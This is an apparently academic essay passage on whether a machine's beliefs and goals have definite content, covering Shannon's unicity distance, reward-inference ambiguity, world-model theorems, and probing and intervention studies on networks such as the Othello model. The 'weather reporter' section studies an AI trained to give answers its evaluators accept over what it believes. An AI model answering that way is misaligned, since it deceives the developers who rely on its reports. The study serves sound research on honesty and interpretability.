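Williams's theory must also deal with interpretations that agree with the usual one about everything near the thinker but go wrong further away. Suppose BLOCKED has its usual meaning inside the robot's building and a different one outside it. The robot never leaves, and neither did earlier robots of its make, so Williams doubts that functions alone could rule out this interpretation. He relies instead on what he calls *substantive* rationality, which requires beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence, not merely consistent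 with one another. He could presumably use the same requirement against quaddition, since it is hard to see what reason anyone would have for a break at 57.

Williams also tries to exclude Block's conversation machine. He holds that an interpretation has to suit the kind of internal states a thinker has. Sally's states might resemble sentences, and an octopus's might resemble maps, but the machine has only positions in an enormous table, so the correct interpretation of Sally's states can't apply to the machine's. This may not show that the machine lacks Sally's beliefs, since we might still assign them to positions in its table, as McCarthy's criteria allowed.

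Williams tries to get definite content from physical facts together with facts about when beliefs and actions are justified, which he treats as basic. Quine's followers can refuse to accept the facts about justification, or ask which physical facts make one standard of justification the correct one. Kripke's sceptic can ask why it is justified to answer 125 and not 5. Williams can't reply only that we meant addition, because that would assume what he set out to explain. He needs the standard to hold independently of what we meant.

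The standard of rationality is especially hard to apply to machines. Williams intends his framework to cover future general AI as well as people, octopuses and groups. But he notes that our theories of justification assume a human psychology, and that we have no ready account of alien rationality. If a robot doesn't reason as we do, we might know every physical fact about it and the function of every part, and still not know which interpretation would make it most reasonable.

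## How far behaviour narrows the possible interpretations

Williams relies on standards of reasonableness to choose between interpretations that fit everything a machine does. We might need fewer such standards if a large enough sample of a machine's behaviour excluded nearly every interpretation but one. McCarthy expected something like this, which is why he compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram. A solver guesses at the cipher and at parts of the message until both make sense. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he thought only very short cryptograms were likely to have rival solutions.

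### How long a cryptogram has to be

Suppose someone encodes an English message by replacing each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacement throughout. The coded message XQJB could then mean OPEN, SHUT or any other four-letter word with no repeated letter. A longer message has fewer possible solutions, and in 1949 Claude Shannon showed how to estimate the length at which only one is left.

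There are 26! ways to match up the two alphabets, about 4 × 10^26, so specifying the key takes log2(26!) or about 88 bits. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a letter of ordinary prose carries only about 1.5. The other 3.2 bits are redundant. This redundancy exposes wrong keys, because they nearly always turn the cryptogram into gibberish. For a cryptogram of n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that would still produce passable English is roughly 2^(88 − 3.2n). That number falls to one at about 28 letters (88 divided by 3.2), which Shannon called the *unicity distance*. By 40 letters it is about one in a trillion.

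The calculation assumes that the solver knows the message is in English. If the message could be any string of letters, no letter would be redundant, and no amount of text would be enough to find the key. The calculation also assumes a limited set of keys. A *one-time pad* shifts each letter by a separate random amount, so each new letter adds 4.7 bits to the key but only 3.2 bits of evidence about it. More text therefore never reveals the key, and a coded message of a thousand letters could stand for any thousand letters of English.

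McCarthy's criteria describe what a sensible set of beliefs looks like, much as a dictionary and a grammar describe English, so someone interpreting a machine has something like a known language to work with. But nobody has measured how many interpretations the criteria rule out for each hour of observed behaviour.

Someone interpreting a machine's behaviour may not have a limited set of interpretations to choose from, as a codebreaker often has a limited set of keys. If we may credit the machine with any beliefs, any goals and any way of getting from these to action, its behaviour is like a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which can be decoded as any text of the same length. For example, an interpretation on which F changes its meaning next January is like a key that someone has extended to suit the later part of the message.

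The corridor robot's behaviour also provides only limited evidence for interpreting it. Once an engineer has tried every possible sensor reading, watching the robot meet locked doors for another year would reveal nothing new. A robot with many tasks and several senses gives an interpreter much more evidence.

Cryptograms also have authors, so although someone who intercepts XQJB may never find out whether it means OPEN or SHUT, the sender wrote one or the other. Shannon's formula measures how much evidence a solver needs to find a message that already exists, but it can't show that a machine has such a message. A shortage of evidence about F therefore would not prove that its content is indeterminate, and ample evidence would help only if F has definite content.

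### Trading beliefs against desires

McCarthy remarked that we might need to treat beliefs and goals together. The reason is that we can replace almost any belief with another if we are free to adjust the robot's desires to match. For example, when the corridor robot turns back from a locked door, we naturally say that it thinks the way is blocked and wants to get through, but it would also turn back if it thought the way was clear and wanted to avoid the corridor.

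Further trials can decide between the two interpretations. The best ones put the robot in a situation where it has the same beliefs on both interpretations, so that only its desires could make a difference to what it does. If a caretaker opens the door and leaves the corridor empty, the robot believes on either interpretation that the way is clear. It will go in if it wants to get through, and turn away if it wants to avoid the corridor. The robot goes in, so the second interpretation fails. We can also vary the evidence while the goal stays the same, for instance by closing one of two equally long routes to the same office and seeing whether the robot takes the other.

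Someone could rescue the second interpretation by changing the belief as well. On this *reversed* interpretation, the robot takes closed corridors for open ones and open ones for closed, and it wants to avoid getting through. It enters the empty corridor because it thinks it will be stopped. This fits every trial so far, and no trial of the first kind can test it, because the two interpretations now always disagree about what the robot believes.

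We could object that the reversed robot is almost always disappointed. It has tried to avoid its destination a thousand times and has arrived nearly every time, so if it learned from experience, it would have changed its mind by now. This objection has little force for the corridor robot, which does not learn. Even if a robot does learn, we could reverse its lessons as well, by interpreting it as thinking that it has failed to arrive whenever it arrives.

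Lewis's principle that Karl should mostly believe what his evidence supports would exclude the reversed interpretation, since a wall 0.4 m ahead is poor evidence for an open corridor. But we are assuming this principle independently of the trials. Without it, one might still argue that the reversed interpretation is far more complicated, because we would have to reverse what the robot thinks about doors and arriving, its reasons for calling a caretaker, and so on.

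### Why simplicity does not choose

Behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants, because the same behaviour also fits the opposite wants if the person is assumed to act on them in the opposite way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows the environment and exactly what a person would do in every situation, so that more watching would add nothing. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors, including false beliefs. A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) is what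 the person does.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner to fit the observed behaviour. The planner only has to ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. It can do this however complex the behaviour is, because it can contain as much detail as we like.

Researchers already knew of two milder kinds of ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. Doubling every reward changes neither an agent's best action nor its order of preference, so this ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear when we watch an agent who always acts optimally in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward function is worse because it may remain however many tasks we watch.

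Theorists usually get round results of this kind by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They described several unwelcome pairs that are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. The pairs for the corridor robot are as follows.

| Pair | What the robot wants | How it chooses |
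|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To deliver parcels | It takes the route that seems most likely to get it there |
| Indifferent | Nothing | It turns back at low readings, whatever it wants |
| Greedy | To make exactly the movements it makes | It does what it most wants at that moment |
| Anti-greedy | To make any movement except those it makes | It does what it least wants at that moment |
| Reversed | To fail to deliver parcels | It takes the route that seems least likely to give it what it wants |

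The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are all almost as short as a pair that fits the behaviour can be. In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function gives the behaviour, so a description of the behaviour is hardly longer than a description of the simplest pair. A few more instructions then turn that description into any of the three pairs. For the greedy pair, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that looks for the highest immediate reward.

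The reversed pair is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The behaviour is identical, because (−p)(−R) = p(R), and the description is only a couple of symbols longer. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

The theorem depends on which programming language we use to measure length. We could invent a language with a one-character name for the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, although they admit that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They only conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number,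 affect what that person will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of every such effect. The corridor robot has no such quirks, so its sensible pair may be as short as the others, but simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

McCarthy never proposed to rely on simplicity alone. He also required that a machine do what it believes will achieve its goals, which excludes the anti-greedy and reversed pairs. The greedy pair is harder to exclude because under it the robot always does exactly what it wants, and so is perfectly rational by this measure. The pair seems wrong because we can say what the robot wants only by watching what it does, as with the apple's desire to fall. The greedy pair also removes any reason to give the robot beliefs about corridors. If the robot wants to turn whenever the reading is low, F need only record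 the reading.

To exclude the greedy pair, we must require that goals concern outcomes, or at least resemble goals we recognise. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements *normative assumptions* and argue that we can never derive them from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about one another's desires and irrationality, so people must share some such assumptions. That seems right, but agreement among people does not show that the assumptions are correct for a machine.

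### What a competent agent's behaviour reveals

More encouraging results come from assuming that an agent is competent and asking what it must have learned. An older theorem, often quoted as proving that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it, shows much less, because under its definition a rule that gives the same response to everything can count as a model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result closer to the quoted claim.

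The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and receives a *utility*, a score for how well things turn out. The decision must not affect the facts on which the score depends, so the theorem covers choosing a diagnosis but not choosing a treatment. The agent must also decide well after a large range of changes to its surroundings. These changes, called *interventions*, fix or alter one variable at a time, or do so with some probability, and the agent may be told which change has occurred. Under these conditions, for almost all such tasks, someone who knows the utility function and sees the agent's decisions after every change can work out a diagram of which variables cause which, and the probabilities that go with it, for every variable that affects the utility.

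A robot's decisions can reveal the probabilities it assigns, even if it never states them. Suppose a robot must choose between a short route through a door, which takes two minutes if the door is open and six if it is shut, and a long route that always takes four. The short route is faster on average when the chance that the door is shut is below one half. Now we tell the robot that someone will shut the door with probability q and will otherwise leave it alone. As we increase q from zero, the robot keeps to the short route until q reaches 0.375, then switches. If p is the probability it assigns to the door being shut already, it switched when q + (1 − q)p = 0.5, which gives p = 0.2.

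If the agent always makes the best decision, we recover the diagram and probabilities exactly. If its decisions are slightly worse, the probabilities we recover are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. The phrase "almost all" excludes finely balanced cases in which some variable never affects the expected utility, and so never affects the best decision.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction to single decisions in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent moves through a world with finitely many states, which it sees in full. It can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between them never change. The agent has to achieve many different goals, rather than cope with changes to its surroundings. Some goals are sequences of steps, and others offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either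 repair a machine by a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then its choices alone determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, and the error in that estimate is at most

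√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent always has at least nine-tenths of the best possible chance of success, the estimate is within about 0.11 of P when n is 51, and within about 0.03 when n is 501. So even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information if it does reasonably well at long enough tasks.

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a door sticks, and we want to know how often it opens when the robot pushes it. We ask the robot either to press the left button and then have the door open on at most k of 20 pushes, or to press the right button and then have it open on more than k. A competent robot presses the button for whichever outcome is more likely. If we raise k and the robot switches from the right button to the left when k reaches 14, the door opens on about seven pushes in ten.

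The result does not apply to a *myopic* agent, which cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about any particular probability, even when they are all optimal. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Similarly, the corridor robot has one fixed job and one fixed response, so neither theorem guarantees that it contains a model of anything.

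The theorem requires an agent to do well at every goal, which no real agent does. To test agents that fall short of this, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on different amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to manage longer tasks.

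### Known goals and known competence

These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the two sets of results start from different information. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of goal, environment and behaviour, in which knowing two lets us work out the third. Planning works out behaviour from the environment and the goal. Attempts to infer a person's goals usually work from the environment and the behaviour. Richens and colleagues recover the environment from the goal and the behaviour.

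All three theorems need the assumption that the robot is competent, which Armstrong and Mindermann leave open. In the two-route example, the observer worked out that p was 0.2 only by assuming that the robot prefers short journeys and is good at choosing them. If the robot wanted long journeys and understood that someone might shut the door, its choice would have changed in the opposite direction. But its actual behaviour also fits a robot that wants long journeys and takes "shut the door" to mean "open it". The theorems exclude this interpretation by assuming competence, which is reasonable for an engineer who set the goals and can see the results. The assumption is less help to someone trying to establish the robot's goals from behaviour alone.

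What the observer recovers may also differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues recover how the environment actually works, up to a known error. They say that their theorem shows neither how the agent uses this information nor what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They contrast their result with earlier theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, that assign beliefs and utilities to any agent whose preferences are consistent enough. Those theorems may assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random and clearly has not had to learn anything.

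We can get closer to belief by assuming instead that the agent does well according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, which could be mistaken, as beliefs can. But this assumes that the agent has such a model and mostly acts on it. An interpretationist would readily accept that, since on that view having a model mostly consists in acting as if one had it. Someone who agrees with Searle will say that we have assumed what we were trying to find out.

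The behaviour of a more competent robot than ours would narrow the possible contents of F. Suppose we tell such a robot that balloons are loose in the building, and it starts to drive on through brief low readings. When we tell it that its sensor is faulty, it uses its bumper instead. When we tell it that its motor is failing, it stays at its charging point but still reports the corridor as open. To adjust in all these ways, rather than turn back every time as the original robot does, it must carry information that distinguishes low readings, nearby objects, blocked corridors and failed journeys.

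The procedures cannot distinguish between interpretations that agree about every possible change, such as the shifted map of the three rooms. They also start from states or variables that the observer has chosen. If a robot divides up the world differently, the recovered model will describe the robot's information in our terms and may not show that the robot uses different ones.

### The weather reporter

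Even a very capable agent with accurate information may not tell us what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied whether training could ensure that it does. Their main example is an AI system that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about those three, but they have no measurements of sunshine, so they can only reward answers about sunshine that seem right to them.

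Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it gives what the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. A football referee who trusts his linesmen and repeats a mistaken offside call from one of them is honest but not truthful. But if an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations settle the answer, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This suggests the obvious plan of rewarding true answers and expecting honesty to follow.

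The plan may instead produce an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept. Suppose the evaluators assume that every warm day is sunny. If they make this mistake during training and the system can learn to predict it, answering "sunny" on a warm, overcast day earns the most reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that under these conditions every agent that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator.

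The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training. This would be the case if all the warm days in the training reports really were sunny. The honest agent and the simulator then give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only later, when a report arrives from a place with warm, overcast days. The training method may produce the simulator if it is *indifferent* between agents that perform equally well, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce either.

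The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, not how likely the simulator is, and it depends mostly on the condition of indifference. A training method based only on behaviour might still tend to produce honest agents, for instance because they were simpler to learn. The theorem would not apply to developers who understood that tendency well enough to rely on it. Nobody seems to have shown that training has such a tendency, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives reason not to expect simplicity to favour the answer we would like.

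The theorem assumes that the weather reporter has definite beliefs, so it does not show that those beliefs are indeterminate. Friedl and colleagues give the agent a model of the world and assume that this model contains the same variables as ours and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The honest agent and the simulator differ in a definite way, and they would give different answers on a warm, overcast day. The developers do not know which one they have, just as we did not know the threshold of the robot in the sealed case. If they installed a sunshine recorder, they could check answers that they previously had to take on trust.

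What a robot believes could be indeterminate where these assumptions fail. Friedl and colleagues themselves ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's model of the world. If the reporter's model contained only a mixture of brightness, warmth and the words people use for good weather, there might be no fact about whether the reporter believed that the sun was shining.

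Armstrong and Mindermann's rival pairs raise a different difficulty, because they agree about every action in every situation, including those that never arise, so no later report could separate them. Anyone who thinks that only behaviour is evidence of belief and desire, and who allows no normative assumptions, should conclude that the choice between the pairs is indeterminate. Someone who thinks that internal states matter too can say the theorem shows only that behaviour can't settle the choice.

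The simulator is a hard case for an interpretationist. On a warm, overcast day it says "sunny". Friedl and colleagues argue that it believes otherwise, because an agent that adapts so well must have an accurate model of how sunshine affects the measurements. They rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem, and treat the model that an observer could recover as the agent's own beliefs. If the same system also controlled solar panels and kept them folded that day, we would have a good reason to agree. But if it only answers questions, nothing it does that day depends on whether the sun is shining. An interpretationist can point to how its answers would change if the climate or the instruments changed. That may be enough to credit it with general beliefs about sunshine, but it is much less clear that it is enough to credit it with the belief that today is overcast.

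## What looking inside the machine adds

When the weather reporter says "sunny" on a warm, overcast day, its answers alone may not show whether it believes otherwise. Its developers could look for an internal state that differs between sunny and overcast days even when the answer is the same. Researchers use probes to find out what information such a state carries, and interventions to find out whether the network uses that information. Probes roughly correspond to the information principle, and interventions to the use principle.

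### Reading a state and changing it

A neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and recalculates the list at each layer until it reaches an output. A *probe* is a separate, much smaller program that predicts a fact from these numbers. To build one, researchers run the network on inputs for which they know the fact, record the activations, train the probe to predict the fact from the activations alone, and then test it on new inputs. A *linear* probe only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it works well only if the fact varies along a fixed direction in the space of activations. A non-linear probe is itself a small network and can detect more complicated patterns.

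Millière and Buckner explain the method with an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model predicts "are" rather than "is". If a probe can detect from the activations that the subject is plural, then the activations carry that information, but the model might not use it. So researchers stop the model partway through, remove the information that the subject is plural, leave everything else alone, and let the model finish. If it now gets the verb wrong, it was relying on that information.

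A state that passes both tests carries information and affects behaviour, but that is not enough to make it capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner point out that a theory of content must still specify what the state is supposed to be about. With such a theory, we can investigate particular mistakes. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If a probe detects "plural" in the activations, and shifting them to "singular" makes the model write "is", the model probably misrepresented the subject. If the probe detects "singular", the model had the right information but used it incorrectly. We could not distinguish these cases from the output alone, because the text is the same in both.

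### The network that learned Othello

The standard example of both methods is the Othello network that Coelho Mollo and Millière cited. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022, presented at a conference in 2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on transcripts of 20 million games of random legal moves. The network had to predict the next move, and nothing in its training described a board.

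The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a version trained without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, while non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of non-linear probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network with random weights, so most of its accuracy on the trained network came from what that network had learned rather than from the power of the probe.

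For the intervention, they picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's reading for it changed, say from white to black. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They had to repeat the edit at successive layers. In one example, the probe's reading had returned to the original colour by the next layer, presumably because the network still had other information about the game.

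They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This suggests that the state represents the board and doesn't only record which sequences of moves could have come before. If it recorded only sequences, the edited state would have no sensible content, because no legal sequence leads to these boards. Yet the network still produced moves that suited them.

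### Whether a disc is black or "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect colours. Their own linear probes, trained on the same network, classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the current player. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, while linear probes for black, white and empty never did better than about 75 per cent. Since the players alternate, a direction that corresponds to black discs at one move corresponds to white discs at the next, and a linear probe cannot account for the change.

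The new probes also made editing easier. To turn a disc over, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. To remove a disc, they added the direction for "empty", and the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

We cannot tell from the network's moves alone whether it believes that the disc on E6 is black or that it belongs to the current player, because both codings could produce exactly the same moves. Knowing what information the activations carry is not enough either, because a non-linear probe can read the colours correctly 98.7 per cent of the time.

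The better evidence comes from how the network computes. Legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent, so a network with this pattern does not need the colours. Nanda and colleagues also found that some components gather information only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's, and that these components switch between black's moves and white's every turn.

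A further experiment could test the two interpretations directly by altering the network's information about whose turn it is while holding the states for the squares fixed. If those states stand for colours, the network should now predict the other player's moves, whereas its predictions should stay the same if they stand for "mine" and "yours". The two contents can therefore be told apart in principle, as the contents of F could when a balloon drifted past.

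"Mine" is still the researchers' label, and McDermott's warning applies to it. The network predicts both players' moves and does not play for either side, so "belongs to the current player" is a safer description. Nanda and colleagues say the episode shows the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white had seemed the obvious categories to human players.

Probes and edits give good evidence here for one content over another that fits the behaviour equally well, but weaker evidence that the network has a single belief about the whole position. In the second half of a game, the network often finds the right moves in an earlier layer than the first one where a probe can read the whole board. Edits to the board still change its moves at that stage, so it seems to use the board alongside some shortcuts. Millière and Buckner report later research according to which the network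 works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. The network could still have definite states about individual squares.

Other networks learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. An unsupervised method matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and the models had learned very similar features of the board.

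### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Anyone can work out an Othello board from the moves, so a researcher can check what a model represents about it. Finding out what a language model believes about the world in general is harder. One approach looks for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in producing text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for such a state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

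| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer | The state marks obvious facts about cities as false about half the time |
| Coherence | The readings are consistent with one another, and rewording a sentence does not change them | "The cup is to the right of the dog" comes out true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" false |
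| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works for every subject | The direction that separates true from false sentences about cities does not do so for plants |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | Researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends an umbrella as before |

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy in their test because true beliefs should help to explain why a model succeeds. Lewis had asked instead for the beliefs that Karl ought to have, given his evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein find that standard attractive in theory, but they set it aside because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the internet. Because their test looks for accuracy, it could miss the beliefs of a model that had learned from misleading text.

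Reading the Othello board in terms of "mine" and "yours" meets the uniformity condition, but a linear reading in terms of colours does not. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model used one direction for truth but reversed it for some subjects, this would count as two ways of reading the state. By the same reasoning, the colour reading fails because its direction reverses at every move. But Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement that keeps the readings useful to us. A model that tracked truth in one way for cities and another for plants could still have definite beliefs about both, so failing uniformity would not show that its beliefs were indeterminate.

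### Why truth probes fail on negations

Herrmann and Levinstein arrived at these conditions after truth probes had done badly in their own earlier tests. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on a language model's activations for true and false sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were very accurate, but the sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and training method. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

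A person who believes that penguins can't fly doesn't lose the belief when someone puts a "not" in the question. So the probes had not found a general marker of truth. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes may have detected a superficial feature instead, such as whether a sentence is simple and positive, like those found on Wikipedia.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels saying which sentences were true. They looked instead for a coherent state, for example one that did not mark both a sentence and its negation as true. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too, because many things besides truth are coherent in this way, including what most people in the West believe and what is true in some imaginary world.

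In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for representations of truth across a wider range of sentences. They found that the truth direction for positive sentences about cities could differ from the one for negated sentences. One of their hypotheses was that language models represent truth separately for different types of statement. They also edited the internal state that seemed to represent truth while a model judged whether a statement was true. If such edits make the model's judgments systematically worse, that is evidence that the model uses the state. All of these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a better guide to how truth probes fail than to how often they would fail on current models.

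Adding negations to the training sentences is easy, but it would leave another problem. Researchers can train a probe for truth only on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, scientists usually accept the true sentences and anyone can check them online, so a probe that detects any of these properties instead of truth would score just as well. The engineer who trained the corridor robot with a single door had the same problem, because a low reading and a blocked corridor always occurred together in that setup.

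The researchers could use popular misconceptions, such as the one about the Great Wall of China, to help separate truth from common opinion. Separating truth from expert opinion is harder, because they would need sentences on which they knew the experts were wrong. They could still intervene on the model to see whether its answers depend on text about experts or text about the wall. But for most facts that a language model has learned only from text, the two kinds of evidence occur together.

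### Whether anything can implement any program

Probes and interventions tell us most if a network computes in one way rather than several. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam raised a general doubt about this by arguing that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a program that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Suppose a program switches between the states OPEN and BLOCKED every second. A stone warming in the sun passes through four slightly different temperatures in four seconds. If we count the first and third as OPEN and the second and fourth as BLOCKED, the stone has run the program. If such a mapping is enough to run a program, looking inside a machine can't tell us what it computes, since we could find any program we liked.

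Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only the states an object actually went through. To implement a program, the object also *would* have to have gone through the right states if it had started differently or received different inputs. Nothing about the stone ensures that it would have moved to OPEN if it had begun in BLOCKED. Chalmers conceded that this requirement is not quite enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial could still implement every automaton that takes no input. So he also required that the program's states have parts, and that separate parts of the object correspond to them. By this standard, a machine implements a program that stores an Othello board only if separate parts of the machine correspond to separate squares and affect one another as the program specifies.

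Interventions turn Chalmers's first requirement into an experimental test, which a stone would fail. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. We run it on 2, 3 and 4, and then on 1, 7 and 5. The sum of the first two numbers is 5 in the first run and 8 in the second. We repeat the first run, but replace the activations we think hold the 5 with the corresponding activations from the second run. If we are right, the network should now answer 12, which is 8 + 4. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps that turn out as the proposed algorithm predicts.

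A network might still pass such a test for several algorithms at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned *exclusive or*, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried the two usual research strategies. One starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The other first finds a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and then interprets its neurons.

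Every stage of the analysis allowed more than one explanation. Multiple circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and each could still have several consistent interpretations. More than one algorithm got a perfect score on interchange interventions, as did the same algorithm when it was matched to different parts of the network.

We can interpret the same neuron in rival ways. Its activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron then computes whether *at least one* input is 1 if we count any activation of 1 or more as "on", but whether *both* are if we count only 2 as "on". The interpretation also has to fit the rest of the circuit, which rules out some choices, but Méloux and colleagues found that several often remain.

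Only some of this threatens definite content. If the same algorithm fits in two places in the network, we may not know where it stores a piece of information, but we might still know what the information is. Rival algorithms are a more serious threat because they assign different meanings to the intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues made sure the rivals conflicted by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail.

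Their networks were tiny, though, and the exclusive-or function has only four possible inputs. Like the corridor robot, such a network puts few constraints on how it can be interpreted. A network with many tasks would constrain each interpretation more, but it would also have many more places to find a rival interpretation, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation let us predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but we still would not know which of two contents a state has. Other responses are to adopt stricter criteria or to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

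### What happens when any mapping will do

An interchange test requires a way to translate a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm perfectly if we allow any translation, however complicated.

The result assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can still produce every output. The first assumption suggests why the result holds. If each input produces distinct activations in a layer, a flexible enough translation can identify the input from those activations and assign it whatever value the algorithm needs at that point. The translation then performs the computation that we meant to attribute to the network.

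Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using a task in which a language model has to pick the right name, for example by completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their translations reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. On another task, about whether pairs of items are the same, non-linear translations scored over 80 per cent with untrained networks. A high score can therefore reflect the translation rather than the network.

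This is close to Putnam's argument, but it still works under Chalmers's first requirement, because interchange interventions already test what the network would do in other circumstances. It avoids the second because the parts matched with those of the algorithm can be new variables, made by mixing all the activations in a layer. We could insist that the parts be individual neurons, but researchers have found that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that one piece of information is often spread across many neurons.

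Most researchers allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues agree that, under this restriction, not every algorithm fits every network. But the restriction assumes that networks store information along straight directions, and several studies have found information that networks seem to store in other ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear translation may miss information that is in the network, while an unrestricted one can find information that isn't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a point in between. Even a suitable restriction might rule out most algorithms and still leave several that fit.

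A preference for linear translations excludes contrived interpretations, much as Lewis's preference for natural properties does, but someone still has to decide what counts as contrived. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the force of gravity and contains a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, or distance squared linearly. The second description may suit the network better because the law of gravity uses the square, although most people would have looked for distance.

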